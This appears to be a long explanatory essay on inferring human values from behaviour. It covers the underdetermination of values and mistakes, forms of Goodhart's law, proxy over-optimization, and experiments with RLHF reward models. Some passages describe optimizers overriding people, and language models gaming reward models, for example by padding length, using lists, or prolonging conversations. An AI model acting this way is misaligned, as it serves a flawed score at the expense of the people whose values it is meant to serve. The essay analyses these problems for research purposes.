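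An optimizer may override a person even if it is 99% sure that doing so leaves their values unchanged. Suppose the person would score 0.3 by their own values if left alone, and if overridden would score 0.295 by those values but a perfect 1 by the new ones. The expected score from overriding them is 0.99 × 0.295 + 0.01 × 1, or about 0.302, which is higher than 0.3. If the person makes mistakes, the optimizer can gain even when it has no doubt about their values, by forcing them to pursue those values perfectly. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that their formalism has no notion of mental integrity or self-determination that would count against this.

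### How economists infer mistakes

Economists traditionally assumed that people choose what is best for them, which fixes the planner. Kőszegi and Rabin argue that this assumption doesn't completely avoid the problem. They prove that even if a person is perfectly rational, any pattern of choices is compatible with any claim about which circumstances are good for them, because how someone feels about an outcome can depend on what else they could have chosen.

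Suppose someone always shares when they have the chance. They may enjoy sharing, or they may share only to avoid guilt and wish nobody had asked. Their choices would be the same in both cases, but an optimizer deciding whether to send them donation requests needs to know which is true. Kőszegi and Rabin give the extreme example of someone who would be happiest if a painful death were unavoidable but who chooses cake whenever there is a choice. Asking this person whether they would rather have no choice but death can't reveal that preference, because being asked already makes death avoidable. Kőszegi and Rabin say we rule out such a preference by common sense, not from anything the person chose.

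Choices can reveal both values and mistakes if we make some common-sense assumptions. In *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences*, Kőszegi and Rabin (2008) consider someone who bets on a fair coin. A bet on heads wins a dollar with probability 0.55 if the coin lands heads, and a bet on tails wins a dollar with probability 0.45 if it lands tails. After seeing six heads in a row, the person bets on tails. Assuming that a dollar is worth the same to them however the coin lands, they must think the chance of tails is above 55%. After six tails they make the opposite mistake, so they appear to believe in the gambler's fallacy, the idea that a side that hasn't come up lately is due.

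This mistake makes other choices easier to interpret. Suppose that after six heads, the person prefers a bet that gives them blueberries on tails and huckleberries on heads over the reverse. After six tails, they prefer the reverse bet. They want blueberries on whichever side they think is due, so they like blueberries more than huckleberries. An optimizer can give them blueberries directly. In Kőszegi and Rabin's phrase, the person's behaviour reveals their preferences without implementing them.

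Someone could instead defend the person's rationality by saying that they enjoy betting on a change. The bets are consistent with this, but we would then learn nothing about berries. Kőszegi and Rabin reject this explanation because it is "wacky" and because the gambler's fallacy explains behaviour in many other settings. They start from Savage's assumption that the value of a prize doesn't depend on the state. That assumption was doubtful for the employee choosing between the city and village bonuses, but it is hard to doubt for a coin toss. Their method works best when such an assumption is this safe.

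Another approach is to let people identify their own mistakes. In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) paid people to report which principles of rational choice they wanted their decisions to follow, and then had them choose between lotteries. People whose choices broke a principle they had endorsed could reconsider, and many changed their choices to fit the principle. This is good evidence that people regard some of their own choices as mistakes, provided we trust their revised choices more than their original ones.

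### Where could the extra assumptions come from?

Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions like these *normative assumptions*. Such assumptions concern what a person values or what counts as rational, and observation alone can't establish them. *Future directions for ambitious value learning* suggests we could encode the assumption that regret is bad, or that lying about values resembles lying about facts. The philosophers' principle of charity would be another normative assumption.

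People already seem to share many such assumptions. We usually agree about whether someone is angry, and we usually agree that being drunk makes people less rational. This is the most natural objection to the argument, because we wouldn't expect people to agree so often if separating values from mistakes were hopeless. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and weren't learned from observation. In *Figuring out what Alice wants*, Armstrong calls the problem "impossible in theory, but doable in practice", because we could extract those assumptions from people and give them to a machine.

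Commenters on that post objected that the assumptions are no easier to identify than the values. To learn how one person judges another's values, a machine has to separate the judge's real standards from the judge's mistakes, which is the original problem again. Armstrong agrees that identifying the assumptions is no easier, but doesn't think either task is impossible, and thinks the assumptions would be more useful because they apply to everyone. Even if a machine learned how people judge each other's values, those judgments could be wrong, since two people can agree that a third wants something and discover after further thought that they were mistaken.

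How many assumptions a machine would need is an empirical question. *Learning human preferences* (Armstrong, 2020) describes an optimistic scenario in which people label a few examples, such as "the anchoring bias is a bias", and the machine can then learn the rest from psychology papers and novels. Without the labels, those texts are just more behaviour, and the machine could treat them like a dishonest politician's speech, which is produced for a purpose. In the pessimistic scenario, values and biases are so entangled in the brain that a few examples aren't enough, and the machine's inferences are wrong whenever it goes beyond them.

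*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) accepts Armstrong and Mindermann's result and gets the missing information from labelled examples. Its method trains a model on behaviour in tasks where the rewards are known or someone can label them, so that the model learns to infer rewards directly from behaviour. This should work well if people make the same kinds of mistakes in the labelled tasks as elsewhere. We can label the reward in a task where someone has to reach a target, but to label the coffee drinker's mornings we would already need to know the reward we are trying to infer.

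*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) infers rewards from someone who is still learning, whereas most earlier methods treat a person's policy as fixed. It assumes less than noisy rationality, but assuming that someone learns is still an assumption about their planner. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) also treats the agent's model of the world as unknown, and examines which actions the agent might take under any world model that fits its behaviour.

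### Does it help to look inside the person?

The theorem covers only behaviour, but a person's brain is also evidence of what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a woman playing poker against a man called Bob. She holds a very strong hand, Bob has been betting confidently, and she calls. She may want the money and expect to win because of her cards, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and expect to lose because of how he is playing. The two goals are opposites in this hand but lead to the same action.

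In ordinary life, we would find out by watching how she treats Bob elsewhere. But we would be relying on normative assumptions, since a woman who loved Bob could in principle act in every situation exactly like one who wanted money. If she were a computer program, we could read her code instead. Both versions call, but the code would show that one estimates her chances from the cards and calls if they are above 50%, while the other estimates them from Bob's behaviour and calls if they are below 50%.

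That only works if a variable named "probability of winning" really represents the probability of winning. Brains don't come with labelled variables, so we would need a theory of which brain states are beliefs and which are values. In the discussion below *Figuring out what Alice wants*, Armstrong proposes looking for the mental models people use and the outcomes they mark as better or worse within them. One commenter was fairly optimistic about this approach, but pointed out that when you imagine another person's point of view, your brain also models their likes and dislikes, and someone has to decide that those aren't yours.

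Armstrong and Mindermann object to using evolution as the missing theory, which would mean treating biases as efficient shortcuts suited to our ancestors' environments and then inferring the goals those shortcuts served. They argue that this would be extremely difficult in practice and would assume that human goals are roughly the same as evolution's, which they certainly aren't. For example, someone who uses contraception isn't making a mistake about what they want.

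*Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* argues that attributing preferences to a person is an interpretation we adopt, not a fact about the world. In the discussion, a reader called Veedrac raised a more fundamental objection to Armstrong's argument. Veedrac replied that the reversal result applies to mathematical functions, and that Armstrong hadn't shown that a physical person competently pursuing good outcomes is at least as complex as one incompetently pursuing bad ones. Veedrac also argued that suffering and happiness are real states and that we know which one we prefer, and compared preferences to temperature. We can invent a scale that gives hotter things lower numbers, but whether fire is hotter than ice still isn't a matter of interpretation.

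Armstrong answered that an outside observer without our instinct for empathy would not attribute any particular preferences to us. A superintelligent AI could predict everything we do and still conclude that we are fully rational, and he held that it "would not be wrong." Veedrac asked whether this would still hold if the observer also understood how our experiences feel. If feelings determine what a person values, such an observer could reject the reversed interpretation, and there would be a right interpretation even though behaviour alone could not identify it.

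A reversed thermometer is harmless to someone who knows it is reversed. Similarly, the reversed interpretation predicts behaviour correctly because its planner seeks out low scores. An optimizer that takes only the reward function leaves out the planner that corrects for the reversal, so it is like someone who doesn't know the thermometer is reversed and turns up the heating whenever the room gets hotter.

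## Does stronger optimization make the disagreement worse?

An optimizer that acts on the wrong interpretation of a person's values may do more harm the more powerful it is, just as someone who misreads a thermometer can do more damage with a strong heater than with a weak one.

An optimizer can become more powerful by searching the same options more thoroughly or by gaining new ones, as it did when it learned to fix the coin. The two often happen together. If two interpretations rank every option in the same order, a more thorough search of those options won't make them disagree about which is best, but a new option might. If their rankings only roughly match, the effect of a more thorough search depends on how the rankings differ.

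### Searching more of the same options

Suppose an optimizer is choosing a holiday for someone. On the *adventure reading*, the person travels mainly for new experiences. On the *rest reading*, they travel mainly to relax. Good food and good weather make a holiday better on both readings, so a holiday's value is usually similar on both. Suppose the values of holidays on each reading follow a normal distribution with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the correlation between the readings is 0.9.

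The optimizer picks the holiday with the highest value on the adventure reading. If A is a holiday's value on that reading, B its value on the rest reading and ρ the correlation, then

B = ρA + √(1 − ρ²) Z

where Z averages 0 and is unrelated to A. Searching for a high A does nothing to Z, so on average the chosen holiday is worth 0.9 times as much on the rest reading as on the adventure reading.

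| Holidays searched | Value on the adventure reading | Value on the rest reading |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.51 | 2.26 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 4.38 |

The shortfall roughly doubles, from 0.25 to just under 0.5. If the rest reading is right, this is also the average regret, since an optimizer using that reading would have found a holiday that scores 4.86 on it. But the person still gains a lot from the longer search on both readings. An optimizer that uses only the adventure reading has no reason to stop early, because a higher A still means a higher B on average.

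*Photons = Tokens* (2026) describes the same pattern in test scores that combine real ability with random error. The score gain from picking the best of N candidates grows very slowly, roughly as √(2 ln N), and the shares of that gain that come from ability and from error stay constant.

The formula also applies when the optimizer uses the reverse of the correct interpretation. In that case ρ is −1, and the holiday it picks is worth −2.51 after a search of 100 holidays and −4.86 after a search of a million. When values are normally distributed, a longer search increases the gain if ρ is positive and the loss if ρ is negative.

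### Four forms of Goodhart's law

The shortfall in the holiday example is a mild case of Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that statistical patterns tend to break down when people use them to control things. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen when someone optimizes a measure in place of their real goal.

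- *Regressional*: choosing options that score well on the measure also selects for errors in the measure. This happens with any inexact measure.
- *Extremal*: the search reaches unusual options, where the old relationship between the measure and the goal no longer holds.
- *Causal*: an intervention changes the measure without changing the goal, as when a teacher alters students' grades.
- *Adversarial*: people with other aims exploit the measure. In a famous and possibly untrue story about colonial India, the authorities paid for dead cobras, so people bred them.

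We can apply this to two interpretations by treating the one in use as the measure and the other as the goal. The holiday example is then regressional.

### When the readings disagree rarely but enormously

A correlation of 0.9 doesn't guarantee that a longer search will help. Suppose the two readings now agree exactly about every holiday except the one in 10,000 that includes something the person has never tried. On the adventure reading, this adds 48 points, however good or bad the holiday is otherwise, and on the rest reading it adds nothing. The correlation is still about 0.9.

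| Holidays searched | Value on the rest reading, normal disagreement | Value on the rest reading, rare disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.26 | 2.48 |
| 10,000 | 3.47 | 1.59 |
| 30,000 | 3.70 | 0.92 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.38 | 2.50 |

A search of 100 holidays will probably include none with the extra points. A search of 30,000 will usually include a few, and the optimizer will pick one of them even if it is otherwise mediocre. A search of a million will include about 100, and the optimizer will pick the best of those, so its choice is about as good as the best of 100 ordinary holidays. The regret still grows, from 0.03 to about 2.4, because a search of a million also includes far better holidays that the optimizer passes over.

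The value recovers in this example because the extra is always 48 points. If errors instead follow a power law, they have no upper limit and very large ones aren't especially rare, so a longer search keeps finding larger errors. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) analyses a goal with values between 0 and 1 and a measure that adds power-law errors to it. As selection becomes stricter, the value of the chosen options first rises and then falls back to that of a random choice. As a rough guide, the paper suggests that selecting a smaller fraction than √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counterproductive, where ρ is the correlation between the measure and the goal. With a correlation of 0.9, that fraction is about half of all options. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of about 0.99995.

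These figures are for a goal with a narrow range of values. When El-Mhamdi and Hoang also let the goal follow a power law, the problem began much later in their example. If extreme values of the goal are more common than extreme errors, the measure becomes an excellent guide to the best options. A strong search is therefore safer when some holidays would be life-changing on both readings than when the largest differences are between the readings.

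Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove related results for errors that are independent of the true value. If the errors have heavy enough tails, meaning that extreme errors are common enough relative to extreme values, very strict selection leaves the person no better off than a random choice would. Stricter selection can make the expected value as high as we like if the errors have light enough tails and value has no upper limit.

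Even in the bad case, independent errors only make the search useless. The search can do far more harm when the errors depend on the options' true value. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the largest errors are most common among the worst options, and the chosen options get worse without limit as selection gets stricter.

They also simulate a recommendation program whose user comes to prefer whatever they have already seen. Two models of the user, one correct and one mistaken, start from the same original taste but differ in how strongly past recommendations change it. Across randomly chosen versions of the program, satisfaction scores on the two models have a correlation of 0.8. Among 100,000 versions, the highest score on the correct model is 56,539. The version that scores highest on the mistaken model scores only 986 on the correct one. El-Mhamdi and Hoang don't regard such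 a simple simulation as compelling evidence about real systems, but it shows how two similar interpretations can produce very different results when the optimizer influences what the person wants.

### Options outside the familiar range

Suppose someone has always had zero to three visits from friends each week. On the *sociable reading*, x visits are worth x. On the *private reading*, they are worth x − 0.01x³, because a lot of company is exhausting.

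| Visits per week | Sociable reading | Private reading |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.73 |
| 4 | 4 | 3.36 |
| 6 | 6 | 3.84 |
| 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 20 | 20 | −60 |

Between zero and three visits, the correlation between the readings is 0.999, much higher than in the holiday example. An optimizer limited to that range will choose three visits on either reading, however carefully it searches. But if it can arrange 20 visits and uses the sociable reading, it will arrange all 20, and on the private reading 20 visits are much worse than none.

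This is extremal Goodhart. Manheim and Garrabrant describe two causes. One is a model that is too simple. The sociable reading would be an example if it left out the cubed term because that term hardly mattered up to three visits. The other is a change in the relationship itself, as when wind gauges read too low in winds stronger than they were designed for.

A correlation is always measured over some set of options. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) reflects this by defining a proxy as a stand-in for the true reward that correlates with it under a particular base policy. In its traffic example, higher average speed goes with shorter commutes, but a policy that scores high on the proxy can still score lower on the true reward than typical human driving. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly argues that a measure needs to be tested under the kind of selection it will guide, but it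 denies that stronger optimization always makes things worse.

### What happens to whatever an interpretation leaves out?

Two interpretations can also diverge because everything the person values draws on the same limited resources. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about several features of the world but gives a robot a goal that includes only some of them. Increasing any feature uses up more of the shared resources.

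One of their examples is a program that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of people's engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. The total value is the sum of all four, but their squares can't add up to more than 100, a limit that represents scarce attention and screen space. The designers tell the program to maximize only revenue and engagement quality, because these are easier to measure. The table adds illustrative numbers.

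| Stage | Revenue and quality, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Program's score | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 6 | 4 | 16 |
| Budget fully used | 3.7 | 6 | 7.5 | 19.5 |
| Balanced | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Further optimization | 6.4 | 3 | 12.8 | 18.8 |
| Maximum score | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the program uses spare capacity, which is good for everyone. Once that runs out, it can raise its score only by taking resources from diversity and well-being. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if this process converges, every feature missing from the program's goal ends up at its lowest possible level. If one were any higher, the program could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise a feature in its goal.

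The same thing happens when one interpretation includes something that another leaves out. An optimizer will eliminate a person's privacy if privacy uses time or money and has no value under the interpretation the optimizer follows, even if that interpretation doesn't count privacy as bad.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that, under a further condition, the loss can be as large as we like if the neglected features can fall far enough. Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, points out that the features may not be able to fall that far, and that the condition excludes any value function with a limit on how bad things can get. In Neth's example, the value of a state is its happiness x plus its beauty y. Neither can be negative, and 2ˣ + 2ʸ can't exceed 20. An optimizer that maximizes only happiness will raise it to about 4.25 and reduce beauty to 0. If both start at 3, the total falls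 from 6 to about 4.25. If both start at 2, it rises from 4 to about 4.25.

Whether the person ends up worse off therefore depends on where they started. Neth proposes that a loss is guaranteed if some neglected feature starts above its minimum and every available state that minimizes this feature is worse than the starting point. This condition seems likely to hold for many people, whose lives already contain some friendship, rest and privacy, and who wouldn't give up any of these completely for more of everything else. But the result concerns only the end of the process, so we can't use it to tell how much optimization is safe before then.

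### Where should an optimizer stop?

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) uses geometry to explain why value often rises before it falls. We can describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each state, giving less weight to later steps. All possible policies in one environment then form a shape with flat sides and sharp corners. A reward function is a direction in this space, and policies further in that direction have higher value under that reward function. The angle between two reward functions, like the distance Skalse and Abate used, measures how differently they rank policies.

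Suppose an assistant is filling someone's free day with walking and music. On the *outdoor reading*, a whole day of walking is worth 3 and a whole day of music is worth 2. On the *music reading*, walking is worth 2 and music is worth 3. The angle between the readings is about 23 degrees.

The assistant uses the outdoor reading and starts with an empty day. Its score rises fastest when it adds three parts walking to two parts music, which also raises the score on the music reading. When the day is full, it is 60% walking and 40% music, worth 2.6 on the outdoor reading and 2.4 on the music reading. The assistant is now on one of the flat sides of the shape, and it can still raise its score by moving along that side, replacing music with walking. A whole day of walking is worth 3 on the outdoor reading but only 2 on the music reading.

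Each time the optimizer hits a side and turns, its score rises more slowly for the distance it travels. Karwowski and colleagues use this to decide when it should stop. If θ is the largest angle there could be between the reward function in use, R, and the true one, the optimizer should stop when

gain in score per unit of distance < sin θ × length of R

In this example, the length of R is √(3² + 2²), or about 3.61. With θ at 23 degrees, the threshold is about 1.39. The assistant gains 3.61 per unit of distance while filling the day but only 0.71 while replacing music with walking, which is below the threshold, so it stops once the day is full. If it knew that the angle was at most 11 degrees, the threshold would be about 0.69 and it could continue, because doing so would not lower the value of any reward function within that angle.

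Karwowski and colleagues tested the effect of stronger optimization in simulated grids, trees and random environments, using randomly generated reward functions. In 19.3% of 30,400 data points, stronger optimization first increased the true reward and then reduced it. The environment stayed the same throughout each test, so these losses came from optimization alone. Early stopping prevented all of them, but it also gave up 10% to 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The 19.3% depends on how the researchers generated the rewards, so it isn't an estimate of how often this would happen with interpretations of a person.

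The guarantee also requires a correct limit on the angle. If the true angle is larger than this limit, the optimizer may do as much harm as it would without the rule. A person's behaviour alone can't establish the limit, because an interpretation and its reversal predict the same behaviour but point in opposite directions.

### How much would an interpretation have to contain?

A later paper, *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026), reaches a more pessimistic conclusion about very capable optimizers. It compares a humanoid robot that moves at random with a superintelligent one that maximizes a randomly generated reward function. The first falls over and does little else. The second is much more dangerous because it may rearrange the world into something unrecognizable.

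They prove that, under certain assumptions, an optimizer that knows its environment can achieve an acceptable result only if its reward function contains at least D/p bits of information about what people value. Each outcome has some chance of being one that a capable optimizer could bring about if it tried, and p is the largest of these chances. D measures how far the acceptable result is above what comes from maximizing an unrelated reward function. For example, if an acceptable result is worth 0.5 and an unrelated reward function leads to about 0.01, D is about 2.3 bits. If p is one in a billion, the reward function must then contain at least 2.3 billion bits. Nobody knows in advance which outcomes will be possible, so the reward function has to identify enough good outcomes that at least one of them will be.

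The main version of the theorem assumes that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other. This isn't true of people, since someone who enjoys one beach will probably enjoy a similar one. Marklund and colleagues extend the theorem to outcomes that fall into groups, with the same value for everything in a group, and argue that the amount of information required would still be enormous. But their argument treats a group as no easier to reach than a single outcome. It is much easier to bring about some future in which a person is healthy than one future specified in every detail. The result therefore shows what can go wrong when values are hard to generalize, but not how much information real human values would require.

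They also prove that a reward function with very little information can still be useful if the optimizer is weak enough. Moderately optimizing the right reward function does better than acting without any information.

### Is there a true set of values to miss?

Most of these results compare the reward function in use with the true one. In *Goodhart: Endgame*, the last essay in the series *Reducing Goodhart*, Charlie Steiner denies that people have a single true set of values. Steiner argues that people are physical systems, and that even someone who knew the exact state of a person's brain could interpret that person in several acceptable ways.

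On this account, Goodhart's law describes how optimizing one set of inferred values increases its disagreement with others. Neither the sociable nor the private reading has to be the true one. Both describe the person well at three visits a week, but they conflict at twenty. An optimizer that has both readings can calculate how much they conflict, but it couldn't calculate its distance from true values it didn't know.

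Steiner also thinks that the whole idea of human preferences breaks down in very strange situations, and considers this bad. On this account, no very strange future would be wonderful in a way that current interpretations can't recognize. Such a future could exist if people had true values that were merely hard to discover.

But if there are no true values, it isn't obvious why this breakdown is bad. Steiner appeals to people's preferences about how others should interpret them and how to resolve conflicts among their own wishes. Steiner admits that this is circular, since we have to infer those preferences too, but finds the circularity acceptable. It will seem less acceptable to someone who thinks that one interpretation of the coffee drinker is true. On that view, all the interpretations an optimizer considers could agree about a new situation and still be wrong.

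A reader commenting on the essay raised a more practical difficulty. Sometimes every option lies outside the familiar range, because the future differs from the past, especially if we want AI systems to invent new technologies. An optimizer can't avoid this by doing nothing, since the world will change anyway. Steiner accepts that staying close to familiar situations could have serious drawbacks.

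The visits example suggests a partial answer. An optimizer could accept new situations on which the readings agree and be wary of those on which they conflict. Four and twenty visits a week are both outside the person's experience, but four is better than three on both readings, while the readings conflict on twenty. This approach works only if the optimizer considers a wide enough range of readings, because with the sociable reading alone it would have no reason to be wary of the twentieth visit.

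The same commenter agreed that situations deliberately chosen to confuse human judgment are especially troublesome. An optimizer can find situations that confuse human judgment without trying to. If it maximizes value under the sociable reading, it will arrange as many visits as it can, and the two readings disagree most when visits are most frequent.

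## Has the divergence been seen in trained and deployed systems?

The sociable and private readings were invented, but researchers have also fitted rival interpretations to real choices, optimized the values each one inferred, and compared the results. An ideal experiment would involve one person, two interpretations that predict everything the person does, and an independent way of knowing what the person wants. Real experiments meet only some of these conditions.

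### Were people judging results or decisions?

In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022), Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues knew their participants' goals because they had assigned those goals themselves. They taught people a game in which a delivery van drives around a grid. Most moves cost a dollar or two, reaching the destination earns $50, and hitting a sheep costs $50. Participants then watched pairs of three-move clips and said which they preferred. The final data set contained 1,812 choices by 50 people.

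On the *results reading*, people prefer the clip in which the van collects more money, as most earlier research assumed. On the *decisions reading*, they prefer the clip with less regret, meaning that the van's moves lose less compared with the best moves available. For example, suppose each move costs $1 and the van moves twice in each clip, towards its destination in one and away from it in the other. The van loses $2 in both, so the results reading predicts no preference. But the van that drives away wastes two moves and needs two more to get back, so its regret is 4 and the other van's is 0. The decisions reading therefore predicts that people will prefer the clip in which the van heads for its destination.

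Given the true payoffs, the decisions reading predicted the participants' choices slightly better than the results reading did. It gave their actual answers a typical probability of about 57%, compared with 54% for the results reading and 50% for guessing. The two readings aren't quite data-equivalent, but nobody would expect such a small difference to matter much.

Knox and colleagues then inferred a reward function under each reading, without using the true payoffs, and calculated the best policy for each function. They scored each policy by the true payoffs, on a scale where 1 is the best possible driving and 0 is moving at random. With the 1,437 choices they collected first, the policy from the decisions reading scored 0.999 and the policy from the results reading scored −12.7.

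The results reading did so badly because people's choices between clips of equal length can't reveal a constant added to every reward. Suppose we add 2 to the reward for each move, changing it from −1 to 1. Every three-move clip gains 6, so the results reading predicts the same choices as before. But an optimizer also controls how long the journey lasts. With a reward of 1 per move, the optimizer should keep the van driving forever and never deliver anything. A van that moves at random does better because it eventually stops.

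The researchers collected another 375 choices to help the results reading. Some of the new clips ended before the third move, and the researchers assumed that nothing after a delivery ends has any value. A clip that ends after two moves gains only 4 from the added constant, while a full clip gains 6, so the constant affects which clip the person should prefer. With all 1,812 choices, both readings led to nearly perfect driving. When the researchers removed only the pairs containing clips that ended early, the results reading's score fell back to −12.7.

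A small amount of the right evidence, together with an assumption, resolved this case of underdetermination. Knox and colleagues doubt that the assumption is always correct, since finishing a job may free someone to do other things they value.

This experiment comes closer than most to studying one person, because everyone learned the same payoffs and the pooled choices served the same goals, but those goals weren't the participants' own. The researchers also discarded the answers of anyone who preferred hitting a sheep to not hitting one, reasoning that they had misunderstood the game or weren't paying attention. That is reasonable when the payoffs are in the instructions. With a person's own values, there are no instructions to check, so an interpreter who discards strange choices is deciding which choices are mistakes.

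### When does the wrong reading do no harm?

In a follow-up paper, *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023), Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found that the wrong reading often does little damage. They simulated people who choose by regret and fitted a function to their choices. If people choose this way, the function measures how good each move is compared with the best one, so an optimizer should take the move with the highest score. An optimizer that follows the results reading treats the scores as rewards and plans a route to maximize their total.

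These two methods performed differently in only 75 of 1,080 runs on small grids. In 73 of the 75, the researchers could predict which method would do better by checking whether driving in a circle earned a positive total. If it did, the optimizer that added up scores never finished, which was a mistake only when it should have finished. If driving in a circle always lost points, that optimizer always finished. Small errors in the learned function determined whether it finished, so Knox and colleagues warn that the results reading often introduces an arbitrary bias for or against finishing.

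Companies train language models in a similar way. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people compare pairs of responses, and a program called a *reward model* learns to give higher scores to the ones they prefer. The language model is then trained to produce responses that score well. The usual method treats each response as a complete task, so both readings recommend the response with the highest score. The readings could recommend different responses if developers trained an assistant to maximize its total score over a whole conversation. If most responses scored above zero, the assistant could raise its total by keeping the conversation going, much like the van that never arrives.

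Researchers can also make one reading fit better by changing how people choose. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) asked people to compare clips from a driving task and tried to shift them towards judging either results or decisions, while keeping the payoffs the same. Showing people the relevant totals worked well, and so did training them to judge in a particular way. Changing only the wording of the question had a weaker effect, which was significant in only some settings. When the researchers trained people on one task and tested them on another, the training for one of the ways of judging didn't carry over, perhaps because it was too tiring.

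These findings suggest that there may be no single correct account of how someone turns their values into choices, because the same person can judge results when asked one question and decisions when asked another. An interpreter who designs the question therefore has some control over which interpretation will be right. That is useful for inferring values in a game, but less useful when the person has already made the choices and the interpreter can only look at the record.

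### Reward models that differ only by chance

A reward model is also an interpretation, usually of a group. Its scores represent what the raters value, and a simple formula represents how they choose. Under this formula, the bigger the difference between two responses' scores, the more likely raters are to prefer the higher-scoring response. Adding the same constant to the score of every response to a prompt doesn't change these predictions. Unlike the constant in the van game, it doesn't change which response is best either, because the language model can't choose which prompt it gets.

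Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested whether reward models with the same training data and similar accuracy would still agree once their scores were optimized. They trained five language models from scratch that differed only in their random seed, which determines a model's starting weights and the sample of text it learns from. They then turned each one into a reward model five times, again changing only the seed, which gave them 25 reward models for each task and model size.

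All 25 did about equally well on comparisons they hadn't seen. At the largest size, they predicted the raters' preferences between summaries of Reddit posts 71.4% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. For responses in a conversation, the average was 69.2%, with a standard deviation of 0.6.

The researchers then had a language model write 16 responses to each prompt and had each reward model choose the best one. Two reward models that started from different language models chose different responses more than half the time. Responses chosen by one also scored much lower under the other than under the model that chose them. This gap remained as the reward models grew from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, though even 3 billion is small by current standards.

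The top few of 16 responses may be almost equally good, so choosing a different one isn't necessarily a serious mistake. Eisenstein and colleagues estimated quality with a larger reward model. On the summary task, it scored responses chosen by a single reward model above ordinary responses 85.3% of the time. That rose to 90% when responses were chosen by the average score of five reward models with different starting points. Using one reward model was therefore worse than using five, but much better than using none. The larger model was trained on the same comparisons as the models it evaluated, so it may have shared some of their errors.

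The reward models' rankings differed more when the researchers trained a language model to score well, which is a stronger form of optimization than picking from 16 responses. The rankings of the language model's new responses diverged further as training continued, and diverged most when the researchers let the language model move furthest from its original behaviour. In some runs, the judge's scores fell while the scores from the reward model in use kept rising, as theories of over-optimization predict.

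Averaging several reward models helped, but it couldn't correct errors they all shared. In the raters' data, about 8% of responses were lists, and lists were no more common among the responses the raters preferred than among those they rejected. After training on the average of five reward models, about half of the language model's responses were lists. On the summary task, the responses doubled in length, although the data showed only a slight preference for longer summaries. An optimizer that becomes cautious only when its interpretations disagree would not have prevented these errors, because the reward models shared them.

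### How much of this is ordinary error?

Two reward models with the same accuracy can make very different predictions. If each is right about 71% of comparisons, they could be wrong about completely different ones, and would then disagree 58% of the time. Dennett's Brown and Jones likewise had equally good records but disagreed about Ella. To show that two reward models were even data-equivalent, we would have to check that they made the same prediction about every comparison in the data, and full predictive equivalence would require them to agree about every possible comparison.

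A test set usually contains only a tiny fraction of the ways a prompt or response could be phrased. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) describes changes to a prompt or response that preserve its meaning but reverse a reward model's preference. A reward model can therefore predict a preference correctly in a test and incorrectly after someone rewords the prompt or response. Since an optimizer tries many phrasings, it may find those errors even if none appear in the test.

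Some disagreements are ordinary estimation error, which happens when there isn't enough data to pin down an answer. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) reports disagreements even among reward models built on the same unchanged language model, with only a small final part trained to produce the score. It attributes them to limited data and randomness in training. Such disagreements don't by themselves show that there is no definite answer.

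Other differences come from what the language model learned before training on human comparisons. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) reports that reward models inherit values from the language models they start from, and that preference training does not easily override them. This fits Eisenstein and colleagues' finding that changing the starting point mattered more than changing the later seed. But the 2026 paper also suggests that enough preference data can narrow the differences. If so, more evidence would reduce this underdetermination, unlike the choice between the craving and enjoyment readings of the coffee drinker, which no amount of behaviour can settle.

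Reward models with different test scores can also produce language models that perform about equally well. *RewardBench 2* (2025) compares eight strong reward models whose scores on its test ranged from 55.5 to 68.5. The language models trained with them all averaged between 59.5 and 60.7, and the highest average came from the reward model with the lowest test score. These results suggest that a test of reward models is a poor guide to what happens when someone optimizes them, though language models with similar averages can still give different responses.

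Two interpretations that agree completely about which response is better can still lead to different behaviour when language models are trained on them. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) describes an experiment with a known true reward function. The researchers made a second reward model that ranked every response in the same order as the true reward but gave different responses very similar scores. Language models trained on it did worse than those trained on less accurate reward models that separated the responses more clearly. The true reward and the compressed version are decision-equivalent for an ideal optimizer, which could examine every response and would choose the same one under either. But real training improves a language model in small steps that depend on differences between scores, so progress is slow when those differences are small.

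These results reveal little about any single rater because the comparisons usually come from many people. A reward model that is right 71% of the time may be missing something about the responses, or the raters may disagree with each other. If half of them like lists and half don't, the model's errors don't show that it has misjudged any one person's values.

### A reward that only works once

Simulated raters avoid the problem of pooling. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) used a program as the rater. It chose between clips using a fixed reward function, with a known pattern of random error, so it was like one person with fixed values that the researchers knew.

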